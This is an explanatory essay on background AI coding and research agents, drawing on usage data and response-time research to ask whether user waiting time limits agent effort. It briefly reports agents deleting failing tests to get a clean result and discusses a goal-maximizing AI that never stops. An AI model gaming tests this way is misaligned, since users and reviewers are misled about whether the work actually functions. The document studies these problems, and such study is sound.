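# Background AI agents and the loosening of latency limits

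## What is a background agent, and what would it mean for waiting time to restrain one?

A background agent is an AI system that takes a task from a person, works on it alone and returns a result. Most background agents run on a company's servers rather than on the user's computer, and the best-known ones write software or do research. Programmers also call them asynchronous agents, because the person who makes the request does something else while the agent works. With an interactive agent, the user stays at the screen, reads along and corrects it as it works.

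AI products started out as interactive. A chatbot's user is waiting for an answer and will tolerate only so much delay, so the company has a reason to make the system stop early. That reason weakens when the user isn't waiting. How much it ever mattered, and whether it is now disappearing, bears on the old worry in AI safety that a machine might pursue a goal much harder than anyone wanted.

### From model to agent

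An agent is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce new text in response to its input. It reads and writes in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives an average of about 3.5 English characters per token for Claude, the company's family of models. A model writes its tokens one after another, so longer work usually means a longer wait. Latency is the time between a request and the response, as the user experiences it.

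A model on its own can only write text. To act, it needs tools, such as a web search or a command line. In a tool call, the model writes a request for an action, and the surrounding software, called the harness, carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The harness also supplies the tools, memory and instructions, and controls when the model runs again. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) settled on this definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." He adds that the goal matters as much as the loop because it implies a stopping condition.

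Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, illustrates the loop with a request to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits them and runs the tests again. All of this can happen in one turn, which lasts from the user's message until the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the same boundaries to measure how long agents work.

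### A coding task from request to review

Anthropic's *Use Claude Code in the cloud*, a help page for the background version of the same agent, includes a sample request in which a programmer wants to stop any one customer from flooding a website's search function. The programmer asks for a limit of 100 searches per minute for each API key (the code that identifies a customer's program), an error for any search above that limit, and a reset after 60 seconds. They also tell the agent to write the tests first and then the code that passes them.

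The programmer picks the repository, which holds the project's code and the history of its changes, types the request, and can then close the page. Anthropic's service starts a virtual machine, a temporary computer that exists only for this task, copies the repository onto it and runs whatever setup the project needs. The agent reads the existing code, writes the tests and a first version of the limiter, and runs the tests. A test might fail because the counter doesn't reset, in which case the agent reads the error, changes the code and tries again. Once the tests pass, the agent sends its changes to a new branch, a separate version of the code that leaves the main one unchanged, and the programmer gets a notification. The changes then go into a pull request, a proposal to merge them into the main version, which a person can read, comment on or reject.

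Other products work in nearly the same way. The user assigns the agent that GitHub (2025) announced an issue, which is an entry in the project's list of bugs and requested features, as they would assign it to a colleague. Before submitting its work, the agent checks it with the project's tests and its linter, a program that flags suspect code. GitHub enforces some human review. The developer who requested a pull request cannot approve it, and automated build jobs do not run on the agent's code until a person allows them. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), the launch post for a competing agent, describes logs of commands and test results that let the user retrace each step, but still calls manual review essential.

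A person starts such a run and receives the result, but nobody needs to be there in between, so a lot depends on the request. Anthropic advises users to send to the cloud only the tasks they can describe exactly, with clear criteria for success, and to use a local session if they expect to steer. The tests in the search example therefore both check the work and give the agent a point at which to stop.

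### A research task

A user of ChatGPT's "deep research" feature might ask for a competitive analysis of streaming services. The agent searches the web, opens pages and documents, backtracks when a lead goes nowhere, and writes a report with citations. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) gives a running time of 5 to 30 minutes, and the user can step away until a notification arrives.

No test suite can establish that a report is finished, and there is always another page to read. OpenAI found that the agent did better on expert-level tasks the more it browsed and thought about what it found. More browsing also uses more computing power, and OpenAI at first limited Pro subscribers to 100 queries a month. So limits on computing power, as well as the user's patience, could cut a run short.

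### From chat to cloud sessions

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the first popular agents also used a chat format. In *Long-running Agents*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) describes the usual picture of an agent as a chat window where the user types a goal, watches the text stream by and at some point stops watching. Google showed an early alternative in December 2024 with Jules, a coding agent that works on Google's servers. OpenAI launched deep research on 2 February 2025.

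Then three companies opened background coding agents to users within five days. OpenAI released Codex as a research preview on 16 May 2025, GitHub put its agent into public preview on 19 May, and Google opened Jules to everyone on 20 May (Korevec, 2025, *Build with Jules, your asynchronous coding agent*). These first versions were not especially slow. On launch day, Willison (2025, *OpenAI Codex*) reported that Codex returned its changes after about 8 to 10 minutes. But OpenAI conceded that delegating takes longer than interactive editing and that users might need time to get used to it.

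Google's Jules left its test phase on 6 August 2025. Google called it an "asynchronous coding agent", a term that Willison (2025) liked and adopted in *Jules, our asynchronous coding agent, is now available for everyone*. Anthropic followed on 20 October with a browser version of its own agent, which became generally available to paying users as "cloud sessions" on 23 September 2026, according to an update to Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* (2025). By then such tools were already doing a good deal of ordinary work. At Cursor, which makes a code editor, cloud agents produced more than 30% of the pull requests merged internally, according to Anthropic's *Giving coding agents their own computers* (2026), the programme entry for a conference talk in May.

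The personal agents of 2026 go further by continuing after a task ends. They fit what Osmani calls persistent agency, in which the agent keeps memories from one job to the next, learns its user's preferences and is always available.

### Asynchronous, long and in the cloud

Willison (2025), in *Code research projects with async coding agents like Claude Code and Codex*, defines this new kind of product, the asynchronous coding agent, as one that "operates on a fire-and-forget basis". The user sets a task, and the agent works on a remote server and files a pull request when done. His examples are Codex, Claude Code on the web, Jules and GitHub's agent.

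The products combine three properties that don't always occur together. A run is asynchronous if the user does not wait for it, long if it takes a lot of time, and in the cloud if it happens on someone else's machine. Willison's research runs are asynchronous but short, and he checks back after ten minutes. A long run can happen on the user's own machine, and Osmani gives advice for people who leave a coding agent working overnight on their own repository. Users can also watch a run in the cloud. Codex let users follow its progress live from the start, and since February 2026 deep research users have been able to watch the search and interrupt it.

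"Long" is ambiguous. Osmani distinguishes long chains of dependent steps, which test the model's ability to plan and recover from mistakes, from processes that run for hours or days, which depend mostly on the harness. Neither kind of length determines whether anyone is waiting, which is what matters for impatience. Even a fire-and-forget agent may keep someone waiting, such as a user who hands off a bug at two o'clock and needs the fix for a meeting at three.

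### Stopping at good enough

Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a standard toy example of the worry that an AI will pursue a goal too hard. A powerful AI has the task of painting one car pink, and it scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Even after a coat of paint, the AI can't be perfectly certain that it has succeeded. Its expected score is the probability that some car is pink, so a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success beats a plan with a 0.999 chance. An AI that always picks the plan with the highest expected score, called a maximizer, would keep checking, repainting and painting spare cars as long as each step made success even slightly more likely. A slightly wrong goal makes this worse, because the AI also pursues whatever its designers got wrong just as hard.

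One reply is that real agents stop when the result is good enough, because more computing costs money and a waiting user loses time and patience. Past some point, the next small improvement isn't worth the extra money and waiting.

In his Nobel lecture, the economist Herbert Simon (1978) describes two ways a search can end. Someone selling a house could keep collecting offers until the likely gain from one more no longer covers the cost of waiting for it. This seller is still a maximizer, but one who counts the cost of searching. Alternatively, the seller could set an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it. Simon called this satisficing, and a satisficer is an agent that stops once a result is good enough. He considered this practical because a satisficer does not have to estimate what further search would bring, which may be impossible in a complicated situation.

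Both sellers might sign on the same day, but if waiting became free, the seller who weighs costs would hold out for more, while the satisficer would still take the first acceptable offer. Likewise, an agent that stops early only because someone is waiting should work longer once nobody is, while an agent with a fixed standard should not. The standard may rise, though. Simon noted that people who easily find good options come to expect better ones, and a user who gets a polished result from an overnight run may well ask for the same quality next time.

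Arbital's entry also cautions that if "good enough" means at least a 0.95 chance of success, a plan with a 0.99999999 chance also qualifies, however extravagant it is. A threshold alone therefore doesn't limit effort, but Simon's satisficer does, because it stops searching at the first acceptable option.

Present-day coding agents are far from the pink-car machine, and a more modest practical question is whether waiting time restrains them. Waiting time restrains an agent if it would have done more on the same task had nobody been waiting. A model can't sense a user's impatience directly, so that impatience has an effect only if someone acts on it. For instance, the user can press stop, or the company can cap the length of a run or train the model to be brief.

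### Effort, scope and means

"Doing more" can refer to effort, scope or means. Once the search limiter works and the tests pass, restraint in effort means stopping there rather than spending the night on tests for increasingly rare cases. Restraint in scope means limiting only the search function, as the programmer asked, even if the login page could use a limit too. Restraint in means is getting the tests to pass by writing a working limiter rather than by deleting the one test that keeps failing. Osmani describes deleting failing tests as very common and cites instructions from Anthropic that expressly forbid it.

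Willison's requests to his own agents include instructions about scope, means and effort. In one, he limited scope by telling the agent not to edit anything outside a single folder. In another, he wanted a text-formatting library, written partly in C, to run in a version of Python made for web browsers. He restricted the means by forbidding the agent to commit any code unless it had run tests proving that the result worked, but he had to ask for more effort. The agent stopped halfway and reported that compiling the C code would take too long. Willison told it to go ahead, adding "I do not care how long it takes", and after one more prompt about a different obstacle it succeeded. This was a single session on a laptop, and it doesn't show why the agent objected to the compile time, but the agent was clearly saving time that its user was happy to spend.

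An agent's effort, scope and means can vary separately. It can work for ten hours within its brief and by honest methods, or it can cheat in ten seconds. A user's impatience directly limits effort. It probably also leaves less room for unrequested extras, though a hasty agent can still edit the wrong file. But impatience could make dishonest methods more likely, because deleting the failing test is the quickest way to show a waiting user a clean result.

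## How long do agents now work without a person?

Most stretches of agent work are still very short. In Anthropic's Claude Code, half of all turns end within about 45 seconds, which most people will wait through. About one turn in a thousand runs for most of an hour, and a few research systems run for days. The answer depends on which agents and users one looks at and what one counts.

### Three ways to count an agent's time

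Published figures use three quantities. Turn duration is the clock time one turn takes. Summed runtime is the total working time of all one person's agents over a day, with agents that run at the same time counted separately. Human-equivalent task length is the estimated time a skilled person would need to do the same job without AI.

Suppose a programmer starts four agents at once, each on a bug that would take a colleague two hours to fix, and each agent finishes 20 minutes later. The turn duration is 20 minutes, the summed runtime is 80 minutes, and the human-equivalent length is two hours per task, or eight hours in total. The programmer waited at most 20 minutes, and less if they did something else in the meantime. Turn duration is therefore the closest of the three measures to latency, but it's only an upper bound on the time anyone spent waiting.

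METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a human nearly five hours. In use of Claude Code, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic discusses the two figures together but warns that they are not directly comparable. METR's figure describes how hard a task is, and a fast agent might finish a five-hour human task in much less than 42 minutes. METR's tests also involve no people who interrupt or answer questions.

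### Turns in Claude Code

Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from beginning to end because it owns the product. For its February 2026 study, it timed every turn in interactive sessions. The median turn lasted between 40 and 55 seconds over several months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as stable. Anthropic thinks turn lengths held steady because new users, who give the agent less freedom, kept arriving.

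The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests two reasons for the fall. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have switched from hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. According to the newsletter Latent Space, the same chart shows a rebound when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

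The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic argues that each release should have produced a jump if ability alone determined how long agents worked. The company concludes that its models could already work more independently than they do in practice, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". It also found that from August to December 2025, its own staff's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

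The argument from smoothness is weaker because people probably take time to learn what a new model can do. A gradual change in habits would smooth out any jump in turn duration. Turn duration also changes for reasons unrelated to independence. A better model may finish the same job sooner, and an agent can save time by dividing a job among subagents, which are helper agents that work at the same time. Harder tasks make turns longer. The data fit the idea that something besides ability keeps most turns short, but it could be the size of the request, a lack of trust or the user's limited patience.

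### Approvals, questions and interruptions

Users give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupt more, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions, so many of those who give the agent the most freedom are still watching it. According to Anthropic, beginners rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent proceed and step in when something goes wrong.

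At the time, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action unless they changed the setting. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would approve actions instead, by default, on most paid plans. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another approach. In October, Anthropic extended the default to most of its Claude apps. The February approval rates therefore come from an older arrangement, in which a user who walked away was more likely to return to an agent waiting for permission.

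To find out why turns end, Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 human interruptions by apparent reason. The table lists the most common reasons for each group separately.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose an approach | 35% | To correct Claude or supply technical details | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
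| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The study's most direct evidence of impatience is the 17% of interruptions that users made because work was slow, hanging or excessive. The category is mixed, because a hanging agent may have a fault and "excessive" work can annoy a user who is in no hurry. If users interrupt 5% to 9% of turns, and beginners and experts do so for about the same reasons, then users end only about one turn in a hundred for these reasons. Another 7% of interruptions come from users who have enough help to continue, so the person rather than the agent decides that the work is good enough.

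So users seldom stop the agent out of visible impatience. Impatience may still matter more than this suggests, because users have little reason to stop an agent that already finishes quickly. If the company designed the agent to keep its runs short, the interruption figures wouldn't show it.

On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it asked more often than users interrupted. With a person at the screen, a question may delay the work by a few seconds. The Cursor engineer Ma points out in *What we've learned building cloud agents* that an agent in the cloud could sit idle for hours before anybody notices its question. Cursor therefore instructs its cloud agents to act more independently than its local ones, so the absence of a waiting user indirectly lengthens their runs.

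### Agent hours in a day

The largest study of runtime, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), compares individual customers, customers with business accounts and OpenAI's own employees who use OpenAI's Codex. For each person on each day, it adds up the time agents were active in all the turns that person started. Pauses of up to 30 minutes between responses count as active time, because a tool such as a test suite may be running. Longer pauses don't count, because they usually mean the agent is waiting for its user.

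On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had 2.5 hours of agent runtime. At the 99th percentile, runtime was about 71 hours a day, up nearly 88% since 7 April. The daily total can exceed 24 hours because it adds together turns that run at the same time. Such totals don't require long turns, since 71 hours could come from roughly three agents running nonstop or from about 430 ten-minute jobs.

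OpenAI's staff are also unusual users. They have no limits on how much they use AI, they know the tools well, and the company has trained them and encouraged them to adopt Codex. Runtime outside the company was much lower, and the median customer used Codex only occasionally during the day. The heaviest outside users also ran Codex for longer, with daily runtime at the 99th percentile rising by about 25% among business customers and about 50% among individuals over the period that Johnston and colleagues studied.

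Running several agents at once may matter more for impatience than running one for longer, because someone who can turn to a second agent while the first works is not really waiting for either. Johnston and colleagues counted turns in separate threads that overlapped by more than 30 seconds. During one week in June, about 67% of business customers and 64% of individual customers never ran two agents at once, compared with 10.7% of OpenAI's employees. Nearly 29% of those employees had five or more running at once at some point. The split is similar at Cursor, where 86.6% of the most engaged users started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of those between the median and the 90th percentile.

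Use inside OpenAI kept growing after June. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on its research staff, found that by mid-August agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays, or about 25 hours, for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. By November the value of the researchers' agent use, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, was doubling roughly every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. That value can rise because agents run longer, because there are more of them or because they use more expensive models.

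### Larger tasks with fewer interventions

People are also giving agents larger jobs. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual Codex users made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. By May 2026, 25.6% did. Over the same period, the share who made at least one request that would take a person more than an hour rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

A language model estimated these times by reading the requests, and OpenAI's summary, *How agents are transforming work* (2026), calls the estimates directional rather than exact. They come from a 0.1% random sample of individual users who allowed OpenAI to train on their data, a limitation that Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) also pointed out. A user is counted after one ambitious request in a month, whether or not the agent succeeded. The Next Web adds that every statistic in the Codex study comes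 from a company with a financial interest in promoting the product.

A person may step in several times during a large task, so the agent doesn't necessarily work alone for long. The first request in a thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve work that would take a person over an hour. People apparently hand over a large piece of work first and then return with smaller corrections.

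OpenAI found that over half of the tasks its agents completed successfully in the six months before September, among those that would take a person four to eight hours, had needed at least one human intervention. According to the company's November update, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 35% of research tasks of that length without human intervention in October, up from 13% in March. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share doubled from 23% to 46%.

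Those are large gains in seven months. But roughly two-thirds of the longer tasks still failed or needed a person's help, at a company whose researchers use agents more heavily than almost anyone else.

### Patient users and short runs

Coding is only one use of agents, and users in other fields may have different needs. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, then focused on the 86 survey responses that described systems in production or in a pilot. The survey ran from late July to late October 2025, and the interviews took place during a wider study period from April to November.

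Most of these systems did not have to be fast. Of the 53 respondents who answered the latency question, 66% allowed a response time of minutes or longer, and 17% set no explicit limit. Only 5 of the 20 interviewed teams needed real-time responses, for example because their voice agents had to keep up with a conversation. The other 15 teams' systems could work asynchronously, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. One system prepares insurance approvals for clinicians. A wait of a few minutes is acceptable for this kind of work because the human procedure that the agent replaces takes about ten times as long.

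Systems that could tolerate minutes of delay mostly didn't use the extra time for long, independent runs. Among 60 respondents, 68% said their agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% said fewer than five. The questions about delay and steps had different numbers of respondents, but if the groups were alike, at least a third of the systems tolerated minutes of delay yet ran for no more than ten steps before a person stepped in.

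In interviews, teams named latency as one reason for limiting steps, along with the complexity of the problem and the unpredictability of the agent's plans. Their biggest difficulty was reliability, which they dealt with by limiting the agents' autonomy. In 16 of the 20 cases, the developers set the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated test environment with automated checks on the result.

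This is the best evidence so far that removing the wait is not enough to produce long runs, but it has limits. A step can be a quick lookup or a slow calculation, so ten steps don't correspond to any fixed amount of time. Many respondents came through the researchers' own professional networks, and models have improved a great deal since 2025. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their percentages as lasting estimates.

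### How much code comes from cloud agents

Companies that sell background agents have gone furthest in using them. At Cursor, cloud agents wrote about one in ten of the pull requests merged into the company's main codebase in December 2025. Ma reports that the share had passed 40% by about May 2026, and Hogan and Saripalli's *How we set up our cloud agent environment* reports that it was more than half by about July. Cognition, which makes the cloud agent Devin, reports that Devin's share of the company's code rose from 13% in December 2025 to 89% in May 2026, in a chart that The Decoder reproduced. Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* (2026) attributes the remaining 11% to agents on its engineers' own machines, which leaves no share for code that people commit by hand.

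Both companies have a commercial interest in these numbers, and Cognition published the 89% figure in an announcement that it had raised over $1 billion. Their engineers also have strong reasons to use the product they build. Cursor had to rebuild much of its development environment before cloud agents worked well in it, which is work an ordinary customer may not do.

Figures for software at large are lower but also rising. Agents started more than 40% of all pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to the company's annual survey of activity on its platform (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). An outside count in Amplifying's *Agent Trends* found traces of agents in 21% of sampled pull requests at the end of October. That count covers only public projects and misses agents that leave no trace, which may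 explain the difference. Neither figure separates agents that worked alone in the cloud from agents that a programmer watched.

People who use cloud agents often return to the conversation. Cursor counted the turns in conversations between people and its cloud agents in June 2026. About a third of the one-turn conversations led to a pull request, compared with more than four in five of those with 12 or more turns. The extra turns may not have caused the difference, since people may give up early on tasks that go badly. But in many of the conversations that led to a pull request, the user clearly came back, perhaps a dozen times.

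### Unattended work and runs lasting days

The two big company studies both leave out the runs in which waiting should matter least. Anthropic's turn durations come only from interactive Claude Code sessions, and the Codex runtimes exclude non-interactive turns, such as those a script starts in a batch. Neither study would include a nightly job that checks a codebase for errors with no person present at the start or the end. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, but these were also interactive.

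The "interactive" work in these studies includes some that ran unattended, because a user can type a request and leave the room. The records look the same whether the user leaves or reads every line. Even so, the studies probably understate how long agents run when nobody is waiting, by an unknown amount.

Anthropic examined nearly a million individual tool calls made through its API, the service that lets other companies build products on its models. Claude classified the calls, and about 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. When Anthropic checked the classifications by hand, it found that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none but hardly ever made the opposite mistake. So at least about a quarter of the calls probably happened without a person. Because Anthropic couldn't join the calls into sessions, the sample doesn't show whether the unattended work came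 in short bursts or in runs of many hours.

The only evidence on the longest runs comes from individual reports. Ma writes that tasks for Cursor's cloud agents often take hours and that the system can support runs of days or weeks. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Anthropic's Mishra-Sharma (2026) describes workflows in which a scientist sets a high-level goal and leaves a team of agents to work on it for several days. He adds that most scientists who use agents still manage them step by step in conversation.

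## Why would a waiting user limit an agent's effort?

Every extra minute an agent works takes a minute from the person waiting for it, and often disrupts their concentration too. How much this limits the agent's effort depends on how much people mind waiting and how quickly the agent's work improves.

### The classic thresholds

Software designers commonly work with three response-time limits. A response within 0.1 seconds feels instantaneous, one within 1 second leaves the user's train of thought intact, and after about 10 seconds the user's attention drifts. The usability expert Jakob Nielsen published these limits in 1993, and Duke (2017) quotes his wording in *Response Times*. According to feelsfast.fyi's *The canonical thresholds*, Nielsen condensed them from older work, mainly a 1968 paper by the IBM psychologist Robert Miller and a 1983 book by Card, Moran and Newell on the psychology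 of computer use.

In *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions*, Miller (1968) listed 17 kinds of exchange between a person and a computer and proposed a response time limit for each. A key press should have a visible effect within about 0.1 seconds, and a routine request should get a reply within two seconds. Loading a program could take 15 seconds, or even a minute, because the user can arrange their notes in the meantime. Miller called these figures his "best calculated guesses" and wanted someone to test them on practised users doing real work.

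Miller based his reasoning on short-term memory. Someone solving a problem has to keep the goal and the intermediate results in mind, and these fade during a wait. He expected efficiency to drop suddenly, rather than steadily, as delays grew longer. Once a delay is long enough for the person to start thinking about something else, a longer delay does little further harm, so for some tasks a ten-second wait may be no better than a wait of one or five minutes. He also thought people tolerate delay better after finishing a step than in the middle of one. If he was right, someone who hands over a complete task should be more patient than someone halfway through working out a problem with the agent.

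Doherty and Thadhani later reported IBM's measurements in *The Economic Value of Rapid Response Time* (1982). A programmer got through about 180 commands an hour when the computer took 3 seconds to respond, and 371 when it took 0.3 seconds. The faster replies explain only part of the increase. Programmers also took less time before their next command, 9.4 seconds instead of 17. Doherty's explanation, similar to Miller's, was that people have a short sequence of actions in mind, and a delay can force them to think it through again.

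The brief is also the source of the "Doherty threshold", a popular rule that computers should respond within 400 milliseconds, although Doherty and Thadhani argue for response times below one second and don't single out 400 milliseconds. The web developer Rupert (2015), in *Doherty Threshold*, describes coming across the rule in a television drama. The programmer Beck, in *The Precious Eyeblink*, defends 400 milliseconds as a practical target but concedes that it is "not a universal cognitive constant". The 0.1-second limit is approximate too. In a 2017 experiment that Web Performance Calendar discusses, the shortest delay people could notice when using a mouse averaged 65 milliseconds and ranged from 34 to 137.

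There is decent evidence that delays of a few seconds slow people down, but only weak evidence for any exact cutoff. All of this evidence comes from people who gave a computer one small command after another. An agent may carry out dozens of commands for a single request, so I wouldn't expect the same limits to apply to someone waiting for a finished bug fix.

### Waiting for AI answers

Chatbot users seem more patient than the classic limits suggest. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people did short writing or advice tasks with a chatbot that began its answers after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People sent about the same number of requests whatever the delay. Those who waited 2 seconds rated the answers slightly less thoughtful, at 5.8 on a seven-point scale versus 6.1 in the other two groups.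 Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking.

A few participants, twelve in all, did describe changing their behaviour, for example by packing more into each request. Seven of them were in the 20-second group. Tan and colleagues cautiously suggest that long waits may lead people to accept a usable answer instead of asking for a better one. But the participants were paid to finish their tasks, so the experiment couldn't show whether a delay would have made them give up.

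In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied people who were free to leave. Their main source was compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. A simple comparison of short and long waits is misleading because long waits often go with hard questions and long answers. Chen and colleagues therefore also used delays caused by congestion, when a model's provider is busy and answers arrive late for reasons unrelated to the question.

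In 324,029 conversations, doubling the wait lowered the chance of a follow-up question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23%. The share of people who asked a follow-up question hardly changed across the fastest four-fifths of conversations, where typical waits ran from 10 to 40 seconds. In the slowest fifth, where the typical wait was 111 seconds, the share was 3.6 points lower than in the fastest fifth.

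The pattern was different in WildChat, a collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations in which the median reply took 6 seconds. Slower replies again made people less likely to continue, but most of the drop came between the fastest tenth of replies and the next tenth. Neither dataset shows why people left, and some probably left because they had what they needed.

Waiting had no detectable effect on which answer people voted for, but answers shown instantly won less often. When compar:IA replayed stored answers all at once, they won 29% of their decisive votes, compared with 57% when the same texts appeared gradually. A company that relied only on votes would therefore miss the harm from waiting, while one that tracked follow-up questions would see a small harm that grows when waits exceed about a minute.

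### The flow window and the semi-async valley

Companies that sell coding agents assume users are much less patient. *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2025), Cognition's launch post for two fast code-search models, sets a "flow window" of 5 seconds, a number it calls arbitrary. An agent that answers within the window is supposed to preserve the user's flow, the state of being completely absorbed in an activity.

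It also gives a rough estimate that the probability of breaking flow "geometrically increases 10% every second". If this means that a user who is still focused has a 10% chance of losing focus in each further second, the share still focused after t seconds is 0.9^t. That gives 59% after 5 seconds, 12% after 20, and under 1% after about 45, the length of a median Claude Code turn. Cognition published no data behind the estimate and noted that the threshold depends on how complex the request seems. The estimate doesn't necessarily conflict with the compar:IA results, since a person can lose concentration and still ask another question.

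Cognition advises avoiding what it calls the "Semi-Async Valley of Death". *Bridging the semi-async valley of death*, a post by another vendor, Graphcoder, explains the term and credits it to the writer and developer swyx. If an agent takes less than five seconds, the programmer stays focused. If it takes more than several minutes, they switch to something else. In between, they watch a spinner, because the wait is uncomfortably long but doesn't leave enough time for other work.

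This is close to Miller's point about ten-second and five-minute delays. A slightly slower agent may be worse for the user than either a fast one or a much slower one. A company can address this by making the agent faster, which may mean less work per request, or by making it easy for users to do something else while they wait, which allows much more work per request. Graphcoder argues that the first option has limits, because checking a large codebase for type errors can take 30 seconds and running its tests can take minutes, however fast the model is.

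### The value of further computation

In the 1980s, computer scientists began to work out when a program should stop improving its answer. In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) imagined a robot that has to identify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. The longer it analyses an image, the more likely it is to be right, but a correct answer is useless once the object has gone.

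Dean and Boddy proposed giving such a robot "anytime algorithms". An anytime algorithm can stop at any moment and still return an answer, and its answers improve predictably as it runs. A performance profile is a graph of answer quality against running time. In some profiles, quality stays at zero until the work is complete, then jumps to its maximum. In others, quality rises at a constant rate. Still others show diminishing returns, with each extra minute adding less than the one before.

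The conveyor belt imposes a deadline, but the cost of delay often grows gradually. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) separated the value of a program's result from the cost of producing it, including the cost to a doctor of waiting for a recommendation. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) turned this into a rule that a program should continue if the expected value of computation is positive. That value is the expected improvement in the result minus the cost of the extra computing and delay.

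Their example is a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. A program is calculating the probability of respiratory failure, to help decide whether to put her on a ventilator. An unnecessary ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia, so a more accurate probability is valuable. But if her lungs are failing, every delay raises the risk of cardiac arrest. The program has to weigh the benefit of calculating longer against the danger of delay, and when it should stop depends on how fast her condition could deteriorate.

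Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a similar measure, the value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines it as the expected improvement in the decision from doing one computation and then continuing in the best possible way, minus the cost of all the computing involved. Including the later computations matters when, for example, a proof is worthless until it is complete. The next minute may then gain nothing by itself, and a program that looked only one minute ahead would give up at once. Comparing the next minute's gain with its cost is a safe stopping rule only when returns diminish.

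A computation can also be worthless because it couldn't change the decision, as Liu (1999) notes in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a summary of Russell and Wefald's work. For example, a coding agent whose tests all pass might have no reason to run them again, even if doing so took no time or compute.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent is writing a report whose quality after t minutes is 1 − exp(−t/10), where 1 is a perfect report, worth $60. The user's waiting costs $1.50 a minute, or $90 an hour, and computing costs $0.10 a minute. These numbers are invented, but people's time has long cost more than computer time. Doherty and Thadhani describe a slow system at the US National Institutes of Health that wasted an estimated $900,000 a month in user and system time, 15 times the extra cost of a faster processor.

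With c as the total cost per minute, the net value of stopping after t minutes is

60 × (1 − exp(−t/10)) − c × t.

The first term is what the report is worth and the second is what it has cost. At time t, the report is gaining value at a rate of 6 × exp(−t/10) dollars a minute. The agent should stop when this rate has fallen to c, which happens at

t = 10 × ln(60/(10c)).

With someone waiting, c is $1.60 per minute and the best stopping time is about 13 minutes. The thirteenth minute adds $1.72 to the report's value, but the fourteenth would add only $1.56, less than it costs. If nobody is waiting, c is $0.10 per minute and the best stopping time is about 41 minutes. The extra 28 minutes raise the report's value from $44 to $59 and cost less than $3 in computing.

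The result depends on the shape of the curve. If quality is instead 1 − 1/(1 + t/10), the report improves just as fast at the very beginning but takes much longer to approach perfection.

| Quality after t minutes | Best stopping time with a waiting user | Best stopping time with nobody waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − exp(−t/10) | 13 minutes, at 73% quality | 41 minutes, at 98% quality |
| 1 − 1/(1 + t/10) | 9 minutes, at 48% quality | 67 minutes, at 87% quality |

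Removing the waiting cost cuts the total cost per minute by a factor of 16 in both rows. The run becomes about three times as long in the first row and about seven times as long in the second, with the increase depending on how slowly the returns diminish. The run still ends because computing isn't free. If it were, running longer would always add a little value in both cases, and the agent, like the car-painting machine, would never have a reason to stop.

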